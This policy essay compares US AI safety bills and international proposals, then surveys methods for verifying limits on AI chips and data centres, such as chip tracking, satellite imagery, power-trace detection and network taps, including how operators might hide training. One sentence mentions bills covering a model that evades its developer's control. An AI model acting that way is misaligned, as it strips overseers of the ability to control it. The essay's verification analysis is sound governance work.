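Three more ambitious proposals are before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Each proposal would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version of the bill, which she has since revised. That version sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary renewed it on a fresh finding.

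Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require approval before a company released an advanced model. This would do little about a dangerous model that a company uses only internally, whereas the other two bills cover internal use.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to a limit on training itself. The regulator could require companies to accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development, and to keep meaningful human oversight. Officials could presumably cap training compute as one of those inputs. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three bills, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. By the calculation above, 100,000 chips could finish more than 20 runs of 10²⁶ operations in that time. Emergency halting orders, however, would be available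 almost at once. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says these are for "serious and immediate danger".

Another bill would require preparation rather than limit it, as Article XIV did. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. This is easier to enforce than a ban on preparation, because a company can show that a switch works more easily than it can prove that it has prepared nothing.

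The HALO Act would set safety requirements, including a clear chain of command, for lethal strikes and domestic surveillance that use AI. According to Senator Schiff's *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026), it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous strikes. The Defense Department could still acquire any model.

Export controls are the main limit on possession. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, first with thresholds for a chip's speed and for how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its chips with slower links. A year later the government tightened the rule to cover them, and it has changed the limits several times since. The thresholds resemble the 6-inch limit, since officials can test a chip without asking what the buyer wants it for.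 But chips are much easier to hide than naval guns. In early December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it.

A Chinese company can use chips it does not possess by renting them in another country and accessing them over the internet. Amodei wants the United States to block that remote access as well as the sale of chips and chipmaking equipment, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

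Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes rules for companies at home that are nearly all about use. They include risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the industry. The speed limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version and delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By comparison, a delay of a few weeks to British liners mattered little in a war that lasted six years.

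Limits between countries exist only as proposals. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that considers uncontrolled superintelligence a threat to human survival, published a draft agreement. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept at a registered, monitored site. The two limits support each other because 16 H100s, at the speed assumed above, would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so anyone using only unregistered chips would have little chance of completing a banned run.

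Anthropic has suggested a looser idea, a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development. It offered the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a rough model, according to Scientific American. The comparison is awkward because the main such treaty, signed in 1987, required the two sides to destroy those missiles. An equivalent for AI would require destroying chips or forbid owning them, but Anthropic proposed slowing what companies do with them. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the company was serious.

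| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Use, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| California's statute | Law | Use, with extra duties above 10²⁶ |
| American export controls | In force | Possession by foreign buyers |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Use, mainly through outside checks and emergency orders |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Use, through approval before release |
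| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Use, with power to limit inputs to development |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | None of the three; requires a preparation for shutdown |
| HALO Act | Bill | Military use |
| Amodei's plan | Proposal | Use at home; possession and remote access for China |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft | Proposal | Possession, through registration, and use |

None of these rules bans preparation the way Article XIV did. Legislators had good reason to avoid such a ban, because preparing for a forbidden training run looks much like preparing for a lawful one.

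### Where the naval comparison misleads

Article XIV supported limits on warships in the same treaty, but no treaty caps military AI or the size of a training run. If governments forbade companies to prepare civilian data centres for military work, an army could build its own. A similar clause for data centres makes sense only as part of a larger agreement that caps training, like the institute's draft, because converted data centres could be used to exceed the cap.

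The danger is also different. Article XIV was about ships that a government would take over in war, whereas several of the bills in Congress are about harm that a company's own model causes in peacetime. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, covers a model that evades its developer's control, which could be dangerous before any government or army had converted anything. A similar rule for AI would have to drop the words "in time of peace" and the assumption that the owner decides when conversion happens.

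Most important, conversion is no longer the slow step. In 1939 the liners were already at sea, and the navy needed weeks of yard work to arm them. With AI, obtaining the chips, building the site and connecting it to enough power can take years, but switching a finished data centre to different work takes hours. A rule aimed at conversion, as Article XIV was, would gain almost no time. A rule aimed at construction could gain a great deal, but it would limit possession, like a ceiling on the number of fast liners.

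The comparison still helps with choosing where to set a limit. The 6-inch limit fell at a point where a larger gun needed a very different ship, and a drafter today could look for a similar point in AI hardware. The links between chips are the best candidate, since running models for customers needs far fewer of them than a single large training run. But the limit would have to be low enough to slow forbidden training and high enough to allow lawful training, and developers keep finding ways to train over weaker links.

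## How could a rule on AI chips and data centres be checked?

Article XIV had no inspectors, and a naval attaché who found a stiffened deck could rarely tell why the builders had stiffened it. Anyone checking a rule on data centres also struggles to tell what a data centre is for, and may have trouble finding it in the first place. The check requires finding and counting the chips, and separately learning what their owners use them for.

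*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) made an early proposal that covered both. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory. Developers would keep enough records of each training run to show an inspector how it had produced those weights. Governments would also monitor the chip supply chain, so that nobody could secretly gather a large stock.

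*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out a fuller plan. Owners of large sites would declare which chips they had and what they ran on them. Inspectors would check that the declared work was real and lawful, that the declared sites did no other work, and that the list included every large site. A cheat has to get past only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues concluded that a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until engineers had developed them much further. Since then, several teams have built and tested pieces of such a system, mostly on one chip or a few dozen.

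### Finding and counting the chips

Very few companies can make AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A treaty could post inspectors at these factories and follow each chip to its data centre. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes a precedent. During the Cold War the United States stationed thirty inspectors next to the missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia. They stayed for thirteen years and checked every truck leaving the site for a banned type of missile. Chips are easier to hide than missiles, but inspectors could compare the number leaving a factory with the memory it had bought.

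Production records don't help with chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Tracing a chip to its owner also doesn't show where it is. Epoch's survey of large data centres located only 15 per cent of the chips, though it did not look for small sites.

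Sales records reveal customers and quantities, which companies prefer to keep private, but they contain nothing about AI models. They are also easy to forge. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates checks on export documents as low in effectiveness and useful mainly against unsophisticated smugglers.

**Satellites and electricity.** Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and large sites can be identified by their cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a program examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and none below. The table gives their description of each size of site and the time it would need for a large training run, assuming the same chip speeds as before.

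| Size of site (in H100 chips) | Power | What shows from outside | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or very large chillers | 2.3 days | 231 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hotel or hospital | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Little; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 231 days | 63 years |

Satellites could therefore check a limit of 10²⁶ operations reasonably well, because a site small enough to escape notice would need most of a year or longer to reach it. They would work badly for the 10²⁴ limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, which a container of chips could reach in under eight months. Newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so the smallest dangerous site keeps getting smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a state trying to hide a site might conceal 10,000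 chips or more, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

Electricity records have similar limits. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw that much, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as 100 chips. Utilities would have to hand over the records, while satellite images can be taken without anyone's permission. Both methods can be used now, and neither shows what happens inside the building.

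**Inspection.** An inspector on site can compare the serial numbers on the racks with the owner's declaration. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 review of verification methods, rates this as usable today but says it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

Inspectors also have to confirm that the equipment is real. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which American prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro smuggled servers to China and set up non-working replicas with copied labels for the inspectors to count. To reduce travel costs, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that officials could pick serial numbers at random and ask the owner to deliver those chips to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, though no export authority does this yet. The disruption would be small, since one study of 1,056 chips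 found that about 0.45 per cent needed replacing every year anyway.

**Location checks.** A chip can also help to report where it is. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. If the round trip takes t seconds and signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, the chip can be no further away than:

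d = ½ × 200,000 × t

A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a slow reply does not show that the chip is far away, because the owner can add a delay. Regulators therefore need trusted servers close to the places where the chips are supposed to be. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The check reveals no secret except the chip's location, but it doesn't work on a chip that is still in its crate or switched off.

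The reply also has to come from the right chip, and someone with physical access might extract the secret key. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tried identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. In tests on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, the successor to the H100, they matched a chip to its earlier measurements 98.8 per cent of the time, or every time when they took the better of two readings. Each reading took about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who could finish the calculation just 1 per cent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to allow the chip to be 2,900 kilometres further away. Tee and Happel say that the method needs larger trials and attempts to break it.

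Simpler location checks are already coming into use. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and uses signal delays as well as data from the servers. The chips covered are about one in 200 of those Epoch counted.

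Congress may make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting smuggling. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could comply, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The act may become part of the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed a set of chip measures for the defence bill on 3 December.

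The Chip Security Act would leave a good deal to the Commerce Department. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that "periodic" on-site audits would satisfy the act, even if none were a surprise, and that the department would have up to a year to act. Combining methods would be better. According to *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for chips that enforce their own location limits, the Georgetown research centre CSET rated signal checks with physical inspection as the most feasible combination.

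### Learning what the chips are doing

A complete list of chips and their addresses would not show what the chips were used for, just as a stiffened deck did not show what a ship was meant for. A chip looks the same from outside whether it is processing customers' requests or training a forbidden model. Most proposals therefore start with the operator declaring what work ran on which chips, and then turn to ways of testing that declaration.

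**Recomputing samples.** An inspector can pick pieces of the declared work at random and run them again. If a fraction p of the declarations is false, the chance that k samples include at least one false declaration is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 1 per cent of a site's reported work is false, checking 300 random samples gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false report. If 0.1 per cent is false, 3,200 samples give a 96 per cent chance. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on how much work the site does, so checking a very large data centre need not take much more effort than checking a small one.

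But repeating honest work doesn't always give exactly the same result, because chips round numbers as they add them, and the rounding depends on the order of addition. A dishonest operator could blame a mismatch on these differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) separates truly random differences from those caused by the order of addition, which an inspector could in principle reproduce. *DiFR* (2025) addresses language models, which choose each word partly at random. If the operator and the inspector use the same random numbers, the operator has little room to depart from the declared model. The method reliably detected a model stored in a less precise number format within 300 tokens (words or parts of words), and its software is public.

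Recomputing can show that a company's declaration is false, but it cannot detect work that nobody declared. It also requires the model's weights, its code and some of its data, which are the company's most valuable secrets. Re-running pieces of training is a less mature method than re-running a finished model, partly because a developer may be able to fake convincing records of training that never took place.

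**Signed records.** A chip could sign a record of which code and data it used to produce each result. Baker and colleagues consider this potentially the most precise method, because the evidence comes from inside the chip. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets one party run a test on another's encrypted model without seeing the model. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic.

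Signed records are useful only if inspectors can trust the chips that produce them. Researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of several leading companies' processors, and Chinese and American inspectors have little reason to trust each other's designs. Manufacturers usually cannot fix hardware flaws in chips they have already sold. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Limited versions of signed records exist, but none would withstand a hostile government.

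**Power readings.** An inspector can clip a sensor to a chip's power cable and so avoid relying on the chip's own reports. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 930 five-second traces from one H200 chip while it ran seventeen language models and twenty-five other programs. Their software distinguished training from running a model and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, on models it had not seen before. Weight updates during training leave a particularly recognisable pattern. They also tried four ways of disguising training. The software caught at least 99 per cent of cases for three of them, but detection of the fourth fell to between 48 and 88 per cent until they added a second test.

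In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Kimpson recorded the current during permitted work and flagged anything that looked different, rather than teaching software to recognise forbidden work. In the continuous test, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically after three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

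This is the most encouraging result so far, but it comes from one chip and a very small model, and no operator was adapting to the detector. At that rate of false alarms, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Large training runs use thousands of chips, so inspectors could respond only when many chips raised alarms together, but nobody has tested this. The monitor may also miss hidden training, and give no sign that it is failing, if the recordings of permitted work are incomplete or the operator has corrupted them. Running known training as a test exposes some of these failures but not all.

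Power readings are much worse at measuring how much work a chip has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple relation:

P = rF + P₀

The meter shows the power P = rF + P₀, where F is the number of operations a second, r is the energy each operation uses, and P₀ is the overhead, such as cooling and idle power. The operator can change r, for example by choosing a coarser number format, so the same reading can come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or from many that each use little.

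The most hidden work that the energy reading would allow is therefore:

[(r_high − r_low) × C + ΔE] / r_hidden

Here C is the number of declared operations, r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy use per declared operation, ΔE is the uncertainty in the overhead, and r_hidden is the lowest energy use per hidden operation. If each declared operation could use anything from 1.0 to 1.4 units of energy and each hidden one uses 0.8, an operator could hide half as many operations as it declared, even with no uncertainty in the overhead.

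On Nvidia's older A100 chips, hidden work could in the worst case equal 116 per cent of the machine's capacity for declared work, so the meter ruled out almost nothing. The three researchers also built a schedule that hid 41 per cent. When the inspector could re-run the declared work under known operating conditions, with other restrictions, the worst case fell to 5.9 per cent. At a site with 100,000 H100s, that is still 5,900 chips, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in about 13 months.

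**Network taps and limits.** Inspectors can also monitor the cables that link a data centre to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that turns the traffic on these links into hashes, short codes that change if the data changes but do not reveal it. The inspector keeps the hashes and can later demand the data behind any of them, which then goes to a secure facility for checking. An optical splitter lets the operator see everything the device sends to the inspector.

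The device would make it hard to get the results of undeclared work out of the building, but would not detect the work itself. It exists only as a design, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. Taps between the chips would reveal more, but the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around them.

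A limit on the speed of the links would make large training runs impractical instead of detecting them. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international agreements, and five include such limits. An inspector could measure the connection without learning anything about the model, much as an attaché could have measured a gun. But the limit would have to fall as developers learned to train over slower links.

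**Staff.** Hundreds of people usually know something about a large model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A treaty could protect and pay employees who report violations, and let inspectors interview others. These measures need no new technology and could uncover hidden chips or forbidden work. How reliable they would be is hard to judge, because a government could confine a secret project to a few loyal people, and AI is reducing the number of engineers a project needs.

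### The trade-off between secrecy and inspection

AI companies have more to lose from a careless inspection than 1920s shipbuilders did, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model itself. Governments would worry too, since the same data centre might be running military work.

| Method | Secrets at risk | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Customers and quantities | In use |
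| Satellite images | Almost none | In use, for large sites |
| On-site inspection | Layout of the site, equipment | In use, on a small scale |
| Location checks | Where the chips are | Early use |
| Recomputing samples | Weights, code and data, unless a secure facility holds them | Tools exist for finished models |
| Signed records | Few, if the chip is secure | Limited versions, not secure enough |
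| Power sensors | Some details of the work | Tests on single chips |
| Network taps | Few, if the inspector gets only hashes | Design |
| Staff reports | Whatever the employee knows | Usable with little preparation |

The methods that reveal the most about how a chip is used tend to need the most sensitive information. Baker and colleagues suggest a shared facility, in which the inspector supplies and guards the computers while the operator controls what leaves the building. The inspector could test a model there and take away only a short answer, such as whether it had passed. Each side would also examine the other's equipment, since a sensor could conceal a device for spying or sabotage. Vaynman and Volpe expect little from treaties on AI because close inspection would give away secrets. A shared facility could reduce that problem, but it would have to work between rivals, and no rivals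 have built one.

The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that governments could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In July 2026 leading figures at the main AI developers asked the American government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo makes verification hardware, so it has an interest in the outcome.

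### Limiting the stock or monitoring continuously

If inspectors cannot be sure of a chip's purpose, governments could limit the number of chips instead. A limit on fast liners would have avoided the question of purpose in the same way. Limiting chips is unusually practical because few factories make them. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could even halt production if they lost track of new chips.

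But the existing stock is already large. If each of the 20.2 million chips matched an H100, together they could in theory do 10²⁶ operations in under three hours. Stopping production would not prevent forbidden training unless governments also registered or destroyed many of the chips companies already have. A ceiling would also deprive hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses of computing power. Baker and colleagues describe limits on manufacturing as a costly way to gain time while governments prepare defences.

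Continuous monitoring would leave more room for lawful work. Under the arrangement that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient, owners would move their chips into registered sites with inspectors, cameras, and power and network sensors. If the inspectors could not tell what some of the chips were doing, the operator would have to turn them off or, in the worst case, close the site.

The cost of checking depends on how much uncertainty governments will accept. A sensor on every chip would mean making and installing millions of devices. One per rack would be cheaper but would make it easier to hide work. Running costs would rise as improved training methods brought smaller sites within the rules. Checks also carry a political risk, because a foreign inspectorate able to shut down a data centre could damage a country's economy. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve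 any shutdown, and starting with milder steps, such as a request for clarification or a closer inspection, when the evidence is ambiguous.

Monitoring the known sites would help even against a government with hidden ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that someone with a small secret data centre would still want to use the large monitored ones, where most of the computing power is. Hidden chips are still the hardest part to check. As violations come to need less computing, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the detection of hidden chips to fail before the control of new chips or the monitoring of known ones.
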